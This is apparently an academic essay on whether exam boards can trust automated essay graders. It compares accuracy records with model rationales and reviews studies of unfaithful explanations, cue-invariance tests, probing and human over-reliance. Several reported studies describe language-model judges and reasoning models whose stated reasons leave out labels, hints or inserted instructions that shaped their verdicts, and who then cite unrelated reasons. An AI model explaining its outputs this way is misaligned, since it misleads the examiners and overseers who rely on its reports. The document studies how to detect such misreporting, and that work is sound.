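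In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi discuss an apparent paradox: the public can trust AI only if they trust the people using it not to trust it completely. Candidates, for example, might reasonably accept an exam board's results because the board keeps checking its automated grader.

### A grader that rewards length

Suppose the board tests its grader on last year's 10,000 essays, half of which deserved to pass, and finds that 90% of its decisions are correct. A researcher later discovers that the grader has in effect been counting words. Last year, 4,500 of the 5,000 good essays were long and 4,500 of the 5,000 weak ones were short, so passing the long essays and failing the short ones gave 9,000 correct decisions.

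Teachers then hear that long essays do well. This year, 1,500 candidates with short, weak essays pad them until they are long. The grader passes them all, and its accuracy falls to 75%. The 500 candidates who wrote short, good essays fail, as they did last year.

Under a simple version of reliabilism, it is hard to say whether the board was justified at first, because the grader was reliable on essays like last year's but unreliable on padded ones, and the answer depends on which essays count. Durán (2025) gives a firmer answer in *Beyond transparency*, which discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals using more than 1,850 ID photos. It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result did not come from memorising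 the photos. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing known about these supports inferring criminality from the shape of a face.

By the same standard, the length-counting grader was unreliable even while it was 90% accurate, because no examiner would accept word count as a measure of quality. This seems right, but it means that accuracy is not enough to establish reliability. Someone must also know roughly what the system responds to. Wu and Zhang's network received only faces, so Durán could object to it without looking inside. But an essay grader receives the whole essay, and the board cannot tell from its accuracy whether it responds to the argument or to the number of words.

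Explanations would have exposed the fault only if they mentioned length, though defenders of access to reasons might say the fault shows why the board needs explanations. A language model would more likely have cited structure and vocabulary, as in the mark scheme, and researchers have to test whether such reasons match what produced a grade. A more direct method is to add padding to a random selection of essays, without improving them, and see whether their marks rise. This requires no access to the model's reasons, but it provides evidence about what the grader responds to, which a board that collected only accuracy figures would lack.

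Véliz and colleagues describe a medical version of the problem, in which an algorithm learns that patients from a postal area with a toxic factory tend to have severe cancer. When a scan is unclear, it rightly leans towards a serious diagnosis for those patients. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep giving that diagnosis, leading to unnecessary surgery. They argue that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment, not the markers of reliability that Durán and Jongsma propose. This may be too pessimistic, since regular validation on new patients could reveal some of the overtreatment. But the example does show that a record of accuracy can go out of date. In exams, the grader itself can cause the change, because people adapt to whatever it rewards.

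### A grader with persuasive reasons and no record

Suppose a different vendor offers an untested grader. The board reads 200 of its rationales and finds that they refer to the mark scheme, quote the essays and seem sensible, but the board still does not know how many of the marks are right.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports a study in which language models performed two technical tasks, improving how a compiler translates programs and tuning the settings used to train other models. The study compared how often the models' changes worked with how often their explanations matched what had happened. In the task where the models could observe little of what determined the results, the success rate was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. In the task where they could observe more, it was 30 points lower. The explanations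 were equally coherent in both tasks. These tasks are very different from marking essays, and the confidence interval on the 61-point difference runs from 33 to 91. Still, the results show that a coherent explanation can accompany a correct answer reached for the wrong reasons, or a correct diagnosis with a bad answer.

An examiner who checks one of the 200 rationales against the essay and the mark scheme can justifiably accept that mark, but has then more or less marked the essay. To trust the marks on the 9,800 essays that nobody read, the board would need evidence that this grader's marks tend to be right when its reasons seem good. It can get that evidence only by comparing the grader's marks with independently settled ones, which means building the track record that the grader lacks.

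A grader's record should therefore matter more to the board than the reasons it gives. A good record can justify some reliance on a grader that gives no reasons, provided the test essays are varied enough to expose faults such as a preference for longer essays. Persuasive reasons cannot justify reliance at scale until someone has tested the grader.

### Human examiners are opaque too

Defenders of opaque graders often point out that an examiner's reasoning can't be observed directly either. Examiners can give reasons for their marks, but people are not always right about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason and, when asked, nearly all denied that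 it had affected them. An examiner might similarly cite a weak conclusion when bad handwriting lowered the mark. If boards accept examiners despite this, the defenders argue, demanding more from a model is a double standard.

The philosopher Uwe Peters replies in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* that giving reasons also affects what people do afterwards. People who explain a decision tend to adjust their later conduct to fit the reasons they gave, and others expect them to. An examiner who says they took off two marks for missing paragraphs has some incentive to do the same with the next script, and a senior examiner can object if they do not. Human reasons are therefore more informative than the stocking experiment suggests, even when they poorly explain the original decision.

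A language model that marks each essay in a separate run has no such commitment. Its rationale for one essay is not part of the input for the next, so it can penalise missing paragraphs in one essay and ignore them in another. The board can partly make up for this by adding the stated rule to the grader's instructions and testing whether the marks follow it, but then the board is enforcing the rule, not the grader.

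Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that AI can be opaque and still deserve trust in science, since research done entirely by people also carries a risk of error. Buijsman says that people are imperfect at explaining their decisions, but others can judge the explanation and decide whether they agree. Buijsman suggests that the practice of explaining decisions has probably survived because it leads to better ones.

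No board has ever been able to follow every step of a human examiner's reasoning, so it is unreasonable to demand this for an automated grader. But the comparison with human examiners does not show that an accuracy figure is enough, because boards also supervise their examiners and expect them to defend a mark when someone challenges it. Treating a model like an examiner would mean supervising it and having someone defend its marks.

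### Judging the argument instead of the process

Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, observe that society copes with people's hidden thought processes by judging the arguments they put forward, and they propose judging AI systems the same way. For a grader, this would mean requiring an argument for the grade that someone can check, and giving up on explaining how the grader reached it.

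Cakar and Kristensson built a program to help check arguments, because checking every one by hand would take too long. One language model picks out the individual claims in a text. A smaller model then compares the claims in pairs and labels whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. The result is a map of the argument. A user can then add a list of facts, and the program flags every claim that a fact attacks. The researchers tested the program on a risk assessment written by a team of AI agents. They added facts that contradicted statements they had selected by hand, and the program found the contradictions.

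This demonstration is encouraging, but it didn't measure how many errors the program would catch in normal use. On a standard collection of short argumentative texts, the smaller model found about 70% of the attacking relations, so it would miss about 30% of contradictions in similar material. About 89% of the attacks it reported were real.

In essay marking, the program could flag a rationale that wrongly criticised a story for having no dialogue, but only if someone read the story and supplied the fact that it had some, or the board used another model to do so and trusted that. Many claims in a rationale are judgments, such as that an ending is abrupt, which no list of facts would settle. Even a sound argument may not determine a single mark. An abrupt ending and a narrow vocabulary could justify giving a story 19 out of 40, but they could equally justify 17 or 21. If the pass mark is 20,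 every detail of the rationale could be true and the candidate could still have the wrong result.

The proposal works best where the mark scheme leaves least to judgment. If a physics answer earns a point for stating that momentum is conserved, a checker can look for that statement to see whether the point was deserved.

### Who in the institution has to know

Suppose a statistics office finds that the length-counting grader is 90% accurate. Senior examiners read a sample of its rationales and find that they refer to the right criteria. An appeals office notices that a surprising number of the complaints it upholds concern short essays. Each group is right about its own evidence, but none of them knows that the grader rewards length.

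*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) gives an account of how members of a group can share justification. Some members have what Hila calls reflective justification, meaning they understand why a claim is true. Others rely on them or on another source, and are justified as long as they consistently evaluate that source's reliability. People also have a duty to meet these standards in their own areas of competence. A chief executive can sign off on results without understanding the statistics, but needs grounds for thinking that the statisticians are good at their work.

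A reasonable middle position is that whoever has the power to stop the grader should know what each office's evidence covers, and should hear when one office finds something that undermines another's. In the example, the appeals office would report the short essays, and the statisticians would run the padding test. Durán says that in teams that build algorithms, one member might notice what another overlooks. This helps the team only if that member tells the others. Requiring one person to hold the whole justification would be too strict, since hardly any large organisation could do it, and requiring only that the evidence exist somewhere in the organisation would be too lenient.

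The appeals office especially needs reasons. An officer who can say at a hearing only that the statisticians are satisfied gives the candidate a reason to trust the grader in general. But the candidate wants to know about one essay, so the officer has to get a justification for that grade, either from the model's rationale or from an examiner who rereads the essay.

Hila also worries that people who depend on language models for reliable answers will stop learning to judge those answers themselves. For a board, this would eventually damage the record too, because if examiners mark too few essays to stay good at it, there will be no trustworthy marks to compare with the grader's.

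### Three jobs for an explanation

Much of the disagreement about whether explanations are necessary comes from people expecting different things of them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can help users understand how a system behaves, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. A rationale for an exam grade could similarly support the grade, reveal errors, and help students challenge it.

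To support a grade, the rationale must give good reasons for it, drawn from the essay and the mark scheme. *Justifiability and AI* uses a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. The reasons that support a grade are normative, and an examiner who had never seen the model could supply them.

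A rationale can reveal errors only if it looks different when the grade is wrong. A faithful rationale might do this by showing how the grade was reached, so that a grader that counts words produces rationales about word count. An unfaithful rationale can also reveal an error, for example by praising a quotation that does not appear in the essay. But if a model writes equally convincing reasons for right and wrong grades, its rationales do not help a checker find the errors, however well each one supports its grade.

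A candidate can use a rationale to challenge a mark only if it gives a reason they can dispute and the board treats that reason as binding. Suppose the rationale for failing an essay is that it ignores the opposing view, and the candidate points to a paragraph that discusses it. If the board then reconsiders the mark, the rationale has allowed a challenge, even if it was a poor account of how the model reached 19. The challenge fails if the board replies that the mark stands because the grader is right 90% of the time, since the board was never relying on the reason the candidate refuted.

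## Whether a grader's stated reasons are what produced the grade

The argument from explanations assumes that the grader's stated reasons are what produced the grade. If they are not, an examiner who reads a few hundred rationales learns only what someone could say in favour of the marks, and the board can infer little from that about how the grader will mark next year's essays.

A rationale is plausible if readers find it convincing. It is faithful if it describes what produced the grade, which readers cannot determine from the rationale alone.

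### What reading a rationale can establish

Most studies of graders' rationales have measured plausibility. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) inspected explanations from three models that had judged chatbots' answers on criteria such as whether they encouraged harm. They rated up to 98% of the explanations from the two larger models as high quality, and 80% to 86% of those from the small one. The small model's explanations were sometimes too general or did not fit its own verdict. Reading the explanations was enough to find these faults, but a high rating shows only that an explanation suits the verdict, not that the stated reasons produced it.

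Other researchers compare a model's rationales with those of humans or other models. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, measured the similarity between models' and human raters' reasons for essay scores. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) describes a small essay-scoring model that learned from a larger one. GPT-4o rated the small model's rationales at least as accurate as the larger model's in about two thirds of cases. A rationale could do well on either comparison even if it had not produced the score.

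*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which models' scores agreed more closely with human judgments when the models wrote out their reasoning. None of these studies tested whether the explanations were faithful. Some did not evaluate the explanations at all, and others looked at qualities such as coherence. The paper concludes that such work mainly establishes "face validity", meaning that the results look right.

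The scores could improve even if the stated reasons are not faithful. A model that lists an essay's faults under each criterion before giving the mark may weigh those faults more sensibly. But the reasons may leave out what led the model to write them. Suppose short essays lead it to write harsher comments, and harsher comments lead to lower marks. The comments then help to cause the mark, but they never mention the essay's length, which made them harsher. If the model gives the mark first, the comments cannot have influenced it, although they might still explain it correctly.

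### Changing something that should not matter

The standard test of faithfulness is to change an irrelevant detail in the input, see whether the output changes, and, if it does, check whether the stated reasons mention that detail. An exam board could give its grader the same essays twice, once with a note that the candidate attends a selective school and once with a note that the candidate does not. If the marks differ by more than they do between repeated runs on identical input, the note affected them, and a rationale that discusses only structure and vocabulary is unfaithful because it omits the school.

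The test is better at finding unfaithful rationales than at confirming faithful ones. A grader whose marks don't depend on the school might still be influenced by length or the candidate's dialect, and the board would have to test for each separately.

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman made this kind of test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased models towards particular answers, for example by making (A) the right option in every worked example in a prompt. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention the pattern and often argued for the wrong answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or corrupted it to see whether the answer changed. They found that the answer sometimes did not depend on the reasoning.

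Many models now write out long working before they answer, but this working can still omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in questions for such models. The working seldom mentioned a hint, even when the hint had clearly influenced the answer.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appeared in over 99% of the lists of scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning that told them to leave Einstein out. In one version, the reason given was fairly sensible, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. In the other, it was a declaration of hatred for humans. Across 50 such questions,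 the expected item then appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the version.

The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. After the hateful version, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the inserted reason in 1.0% of answers, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. After the sensible version, the rates were 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. Most of the other answers gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover diverse fields. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question for every sample, including the many in which the model had kept the item.

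Making lists is very different from marking, and text that a researcher inserts may not work like text that a model produces unprompted. But the working did affect the answer in this experiment, so it is worth keeping where the board can get it. An explanation that the board requests later, when a candidate appeals, is much weaker evidence of what produced the grade. Hao and colleagues could test only open models, because companies with closed models do not release the raw working. A board that rents a closed model would face the same obstacle.

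### When the model is a judge

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports the standard test on six models acting as judges. Each judge read two answers to a factual question, or two short stories, and gave its choice, then a brief reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the two texts and then swapped them. A label might say that a text dated from 1950 or 2025, or that its author was educated or uneducated. The researchers measured how much the swap changed how often the judge chose the first text, and how often the reasons mentioned the label.

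GPT-4o's choices between factual answers moved by 30 percentage points towards whichever answer was dated 2025, but none of its stated reasons mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories moved by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. Each test used 100 pairs, so the date must have changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts. Averaged over all the labels and judges, verdicts on factual answers moved by about 18 points, and the reasons mentioned the label about 10% of the time. For stories, verdicts moved by about 23 points, and the reasons mentioned the label 2% of the time. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found two judges whose verdicts shifted with labels that their rationales did not mention.

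Marioriyad and colleagues appear to have calculated the low mention rates across all verdicts, including those that the label did not affect. A faithful explanation need not mention a label that made no difference, so a rate of 10% is not as bad as it looks when the verdicts moved by 18 points. But this does not account for a rate of zero when the verdicts moved by 71 points.

A judge might have good grounds for using a date, since a recent answer to a scientific question is more likely to be up to date than one from 1950. But a judge that used the date for this reason could include it in its rationale, and two of the models often did. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales, and Gemma 3 27B did in 46%. Their verdicts still moved by 32 and 37 points, so disclosing the influence did not remove it, though an examiner reading those rationales would at least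 have found out about it.

The same two models also gave rationales that were misleading in the opposite way. When grading factual answers, they mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% and 25% of their reasons, but swapping the ethnic labels moved their verdicts by no more than 3 points. A board that read those rationales as accounts of how the models reached their verdicts would have suspected a racial bias that the verdicts did not show.

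All six models are older than those a board would buy today, and newer judges might do better. The difference between stories and factual answers may be more likely to persist. Essays are more like the stories, where the labels shifted verdicts more and the judges mentioned the labels less in their reasons.

### Cue invariance

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) turn the standard test into a formal requirement. Nobody can observe everything that influences a judge, so nobody can directly verify that its explanation is faithful. They therefore propose testing for a weaker property called cue invariance. A cue is information irrelevant to quality, such as a label. A judge is cue-invariant if its verdicts and explanations stay the same when the cue changes but the texts do not.

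Let X be the texts, C the cue, r the verdict and e the explanation. Cue invariance then requires two equations to hold:

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

The first equation means that the probability of each verdict, given the texts, is the same whatever the cue. The second means that the average (E) of φ(e) is also the same whatever the cue, where φ(e) is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a description of the label. A judge can satisfy the first equation and violate the second if it reaches the same verdict under every label but changes its explanation to suit the label.

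Tapwal and colleagues built a new collection of 1,000 summaries because models may have seen the standard collections in training. The source documents covered business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. The researchers first compared a language model's summaries with those of older programs that extract sentences. The judges chose the language model's version almost every time, apparently because it was better. Most of the experiments instead used pairs in which one model had written both summaries with the same content, to separate the effect of labels from that of quality. Two people checked 100 of these pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

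Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged the pairs under five labelling conditions:

- **Blind:** the judge sees no labels.
- **Truth:** the first summary carries the label of a language model and the second that of a traditional program. (In the same-model pairs, the name of this condition is only a convention.)
- **Flip:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no information.
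- **Reveal-After:** the judge gives a verdict under the Flip labels, then sees the Truth labels and may revise it.

In the simplest format, the judge gave a verdict followed by two to four sentences of explanation. The researchers compared this with a remedy, described below, that makes the judge fix its evidence before scoring. The ranges cover the five judges, each of which made 1,000 comparisons:

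| Condition | Direct verdict: first summary preferred | Evidence fixed first: ties |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 460–550 | 824–937 |
| Truth | 750–1,000 | 825–925 |
| Flip | 750–1,000 | 823–923 |
| Placebo | 230–1,000 | 816–928 |

Without labels, the judges that gave direct verdicts split roughly evenly between the two summaries. When the first summary had the language-model label, three of the five chose it every time. Meaningless badges had nearly as much effect, though they pushed one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, towards the second summary. In the Reveal-After condition, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when the labels changed.

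The Flip results are harder to interpret. A judge that favoured the language-model label should have switched to the second summary, which now carried it, but the judges still preferred the first. Tapwal and colleagues describe this in one place as following the misleading labels and in another as moving against them. Under either description, the verdicts differed from the blind ones although the texts had not changed, so the first equation did not hold.

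For the second equation, the researchers looked at cases where the verdict stayed the same and only the explanation could change. Explanations from Mistral-7B matched the label's description about 43% of the time, those from Llama 3.1 8B 25% to 35% of the time, and those from the other three judges 10% of the time or less. The researchers also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is suspiciously high because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula. The label-matching rates are therefore probably the better evidence.

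In a second format, the judges worked through a rubric of accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. When they could not see the labels, they now declared 710 to 840 ties, much closer to what the human checkers said. Once the labels appeared, ties fell to between 76 and 215, and the judges preferred the first summary in 660 to 920 cases. The criteria gave the judges a sensible way to compare the summaries, but also, it seems, a respectable way to justify favouring the label. This should worry a board, because most graders that apply a mark scheme work in much this way. Padding a summary or making its tone more confident also shifted verdicts, and the explanations often echoed the change.

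The labels seem to matter most when the summaries differ but neither is plainly better. When the two summaries were identical, the judges declared ties in at least 976 of 1,000 cases despite the different labels. When one was plainly better, they nearly always chose it. In an exam, such close calls matter most at the pass mark.

### Fixing the evidence before the score

The remedy, which Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, divides judging into three steps. First, the judge writes notes on each summary under each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, without giving a score or verdict. It can't change these notes later. Second, it scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes. Third, it adds up the scores and writes a justification that refers to the notes.

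The labels had almost no effect on judges working this way. Ties stayed above 800 in every condition, the remaining verdicts split almost evenly, and only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed in the Reveal-After condition. The human checkers also called most pairs ties, so the judges were probably right to call so many.

However, a judge that answered "tie" to everything would satisfy the first equation perfectly. The experiment shows that the remedy stops labels from creating unwarranted preferences, but not that it preserves warranted ones. A board cannot give 10,000 candidates the same grade, so it would want to see the method tested on essays of clearly different quality. Tapwal and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only summaries and did not report confidence intervals or repeat the runs with different random seeds.

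They call cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. The grader that counts words, for example, would give an essay the same mark whatever school the candidate attended, and might always explain the mark by the essay's structure. Both equations would hold for the school label, but every rationale would be unfaithful because the mark came from the word count.

The remedy may still bring the stated reasons closer to the real ones, because the score is supposed to depend on the notes alone. In the published prompt, the documents and their labels seem to remain available during scoring, so only an instruction stops the judge from using them. A board could enforce the separation by sending the notes, without the essay, to a fresh run of the model. The notes would then be that run's only information about the candidate's work. Bias could still affect which faults the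 first run noted, but an examiner could compare the notes with the essay.

### Looking inside the model

If a model's written reasons for its grades are unreliable, researchers could try to measure what caused the grades directly. Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A probe is a simple statistical model used to estimate a quantity, such as an essay's quality, from the grader's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into many components, in the hope that people can recognise what each one represents.

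There is little work of this kind on graders. Fiacco and colleagues (2023) matched parts of an essay scorer's activations with groups of features that people can understand, and Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed how much weight language-model scorers give to features of the text. Both studies observed the scorers without intervening in them. Researchers do not seem to have applied sparse autoencoders to graders yet.

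In the most detailed study, *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined 25 open models with up to about 10 billion parameters, using 75 responses to an English test for college students in Taiwan. They wanted to know whether the models contained anything that corresponds to the criteria the test's examiners use to judge writing, such as grammar, vocabulary and cohesion.

They first trained probes to predict the human score from the activations. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average score, the best probes averaged 0.77 for full essays, 0.63 for emails and 0.43 for short answers. So the models contained information about quality, but this doesn't show that they used it. The signal usually faded towards the last layers, where the model produces its score, and in 14 of 75 cases the probe there did worse than guessing the average.

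To find the criteria in the grader's activations, the researchers took 26 good responses and had another model make each one worse on a single criterion, for example by adding grammatical errors. Two trained examiners confirmed which criterion each change affected. The average difference in activations between the good and spoiled versions gave a "direction" for each criterion. In the longer tasks, these directions were partly distinct from one another.

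The researchers then gave the model a response with spoiled grammar, pushed its activations in the grammar direction, and recorded how much the score rose. They also tried the directions for other criteria. If the model scored grammar separately, the grammar direction should have raised the score most. Pushing in the matching direction raised scores by about 0.17 to 0.36 points for five of the six criteria, but mismatched directions worked almost as well. The matching direction's average advantage was 0.0074 points, or less than 2% of the effect. Huang and colleagues describe this as one shared control with several handles, the strongest being spelling and punctuation.

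This result bears on any grader that gives reasons under separate headings. Such a grader might report that an essay lost marks for vocabulary when one general impression had lowered every score. Human examiners show a similar pattern, called the halo effect, and the models may have learned it from human writing. Huang and colleagues could not settle this because the responses they used had only overall human scores.

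The study is limited as evidence about real graders. The models had no training in following instructions, and their scores correlated only modestly with human scores (median 0.41). The seven models that agreed best with human scores showed the same shared control, but graders on the market are usually larger and trained for the task. Huang and colleagues also did not ask the models for rationales, so they did not compare stated reasons with internal ones.

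Internal analysis has an advantage over a rationale because it does not depend on what the model writes. It can also uncover causes that nobody thought to vary in an experiment. For now, though, it describes how a model treats essays in general and cannot explain why one candidate's story received 19. It also requires access to the model's activations, which companies selling closed models do not normally give their customers. A board that wants a usable explanation this year will get more from experiments that swap labels and pad essays.

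Another option is to build the grader so that each reason affects the score in a known way. According to Huang and colleagues, the Duolingo English Test divides writing ability into parts, and each feature rated by a language model affects the score only through the part it belongs to. The test's developers can then measure how much each part contributed without relying on the model's explanation. They still cannot see why the model gave a feature a particular rating, but that unexplained step is smaller and easier to test than an unexplained overall score.

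### Checking a rationale against the script

If a rationale misdescribes the essay, readers have reason to doubt the mark, even if the rationale doesn't reflect how the grader reached it. But they may miss the error if the rationale is fluent enough to persuade them.

Rationales can also suggest where a grader's standards differ from the board's. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate one-sentence interpretations of what people had said in interviews with mathematics teachers, and human evaluators rated 60 of them. One speaker had said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and the interpretation was that the interviewer was astonished. The human evaluators gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5. The model gave it the equivalent of 2, with the explanation that it introduced information the speaker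 had not explicitly stated. Similar comments accompanied other low ratings, and the researchers concluded that the model was penalising reasonable inferences that people valued.

Han and colleagues did not test whether the comments were faithful, so their claim that such comments make the basis of each score transparent goes too far. But they did get a specific idea about the model from the comments, and the ratings fitted it. A board can likewise use rationales to form suspicions and then test them. If many rationales cite informal language as a reason for lower marks, although the mark scheme allows it, the board can rewrite some essays in a more formal style and see whether their marks rise.

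Examiners cannot clear a grader of bias just because its rationales never mention one. An examiner who checked Claude 3 Haiku's reasons for preferring a story might have agreed with every word and still had no way to see that the date had determined the choice. Checking a rationale against the script catches false statements about the essay, but it doesn't show which true statements had little to do with the mark.

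Reading 10,000 rationales is expensive, so a board might ask another model to check them. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested how well three models find faults in written reasoning. The researchers replaced one step in each of 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems with a step that did not follow. When given whole solutions, the models reported an error in 88% to 94% of the faulty ones but identified the faulty step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. When the researchers deleted 70% of the middle steps, the models still rated the reasoning's completeness at about 3 out of 4.

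Suppose 500 of the board's 10,000 rationales contained a bad step, and a checking model performed as well as the best of these three. It would flag about 470 of the 500, along with more than 3,800 sound rationales, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. Essay rationales are shorter than mathematical solutions and might be easier to check, but they also contain more matters of opinion. Even a perfect checker would establish only that the reasoning is sound, not that it produced the mark.

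To test whether a stated reason affected a mark, the board can change the essay to address that reason. If the stated reason for a 19 is an abrupt ending, an examiner can write a better ending of the same length and have the grader mark the new version several times. If the mark stays at 19, the abrupt ending probably did not lower it. Doing this for a few hundred essays would take little computing, though examiners would have to write the changes. The board would then know how often the grader's stated reasons affect its marks, which it could not learn from reading the rationales alone.

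## What explanations do to the people who check grades

The argument from explanations also depends on checkers being able to tell good explanations from bad ones. Researchers have tested this by showing people an AI system's answers, some right and some wrong, with or without reasons, and recording which answers they accept.

### Accepting more answers and catching more errors

An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate without helping them find errors. Suppose examiners review all 10,000 of the board's automated pass/fail decisions, of which 9,000 are right. Without rationales, they accept 80% of the right decisions and 50% of the wrong ones, and reverse the rest. That leaves 7,700 candidates with the correct result. Suppose that with rationales they accept more of both, 90% of the right decisions and 60% of the wrong ones. The number of correct results rises to 8,500, although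 the examiners now catch 400 of the grader's errors instead of 500. They do better only because they reverse fewer decisions by a grader that is more accurate than they are. Without any review, 9,000 candidates would have had the correct result.

The gap between examiners' acceptance rates for correct and incorrect grades measures how well they tell the two apart, and it is 30 points with or without the rationales. An explanation that raises both rates equally makes examiners more willing to accept any grade, but it helps them catch errors only if it widens the gap.

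Researchers use the term appropriate reliance for acting on advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Ten of them counted how often people accepted wrong advice (overreliance) and rejected right advice (underreliance). But an examiner who accepts a correct grade may already have held the same view, so agreement alone does not show that they relied on the grader. Ten other experiments used a method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which compares people's answers before and after they see the advice. This shows how often people correct a wrong answer after seeing right advice, and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice. An exam board would particularly want to know the second rate, because an examiner who correctly thinks an essay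 passes may drop that view after reading a fluent case for failing it.

### Reasons for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether a paragraph of explanation came with it, and whether it had links to sources, and each participant saw all eight combinations. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, on instructions to justify the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others. The researchers registered their design in advance, which left them less room to pick out flattering results. These are the percentages of answers that participants accepted:

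| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. The larger rise for right answers might mean that the explanations informed people slightly. But participants already accepted 78% of the wrong answers, which left less room for an increase, and the researchers did not report a significant difference between the two rises.

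Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation but no links averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. These nearly identical ratings are more direct evidence against the premise than the acceptance rates are, because participants were judging the justifications themselves.

Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask more questions. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up after 71% of right answers without an explanation, but after only 28% with one. For wrong answers, the share fell from 65% to 28%. An examiner who is as easily satisfied will seldom ask for another reading. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine of them took its explanations to be at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers, though experiments on faithfulness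 give little reason to think so.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern with a newer model and a more practical task. Their 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three points because, as in the example of the agreeable examiners, people followed a source that was more accurate than they were. The most accurate group judged 66.9% of the cars correctly, about eight points below what it would have scored by accepting all the advice.

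### Whether reasoning traces persuade without informing

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), including reasoning traces, the working that many models write out before they answer. They recruited high school graduates and used problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, so that participants could follow an argument in mathematics, physics or chemistry but could not easily check the answer. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

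The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw the full trace, and a third saw the answer with a summary of the trace. A fourth saw a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was correct, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it. As in New Zealand's marking system, a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after the first model had answered.

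Palod and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half of the answers were right, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from these two figures:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the group that saw only the answer, recall was 60.9% and precision was 53.3%, which gives 60.9 × 46.7 / 53.3, or about 53%. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

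| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 13 | 56.2% |
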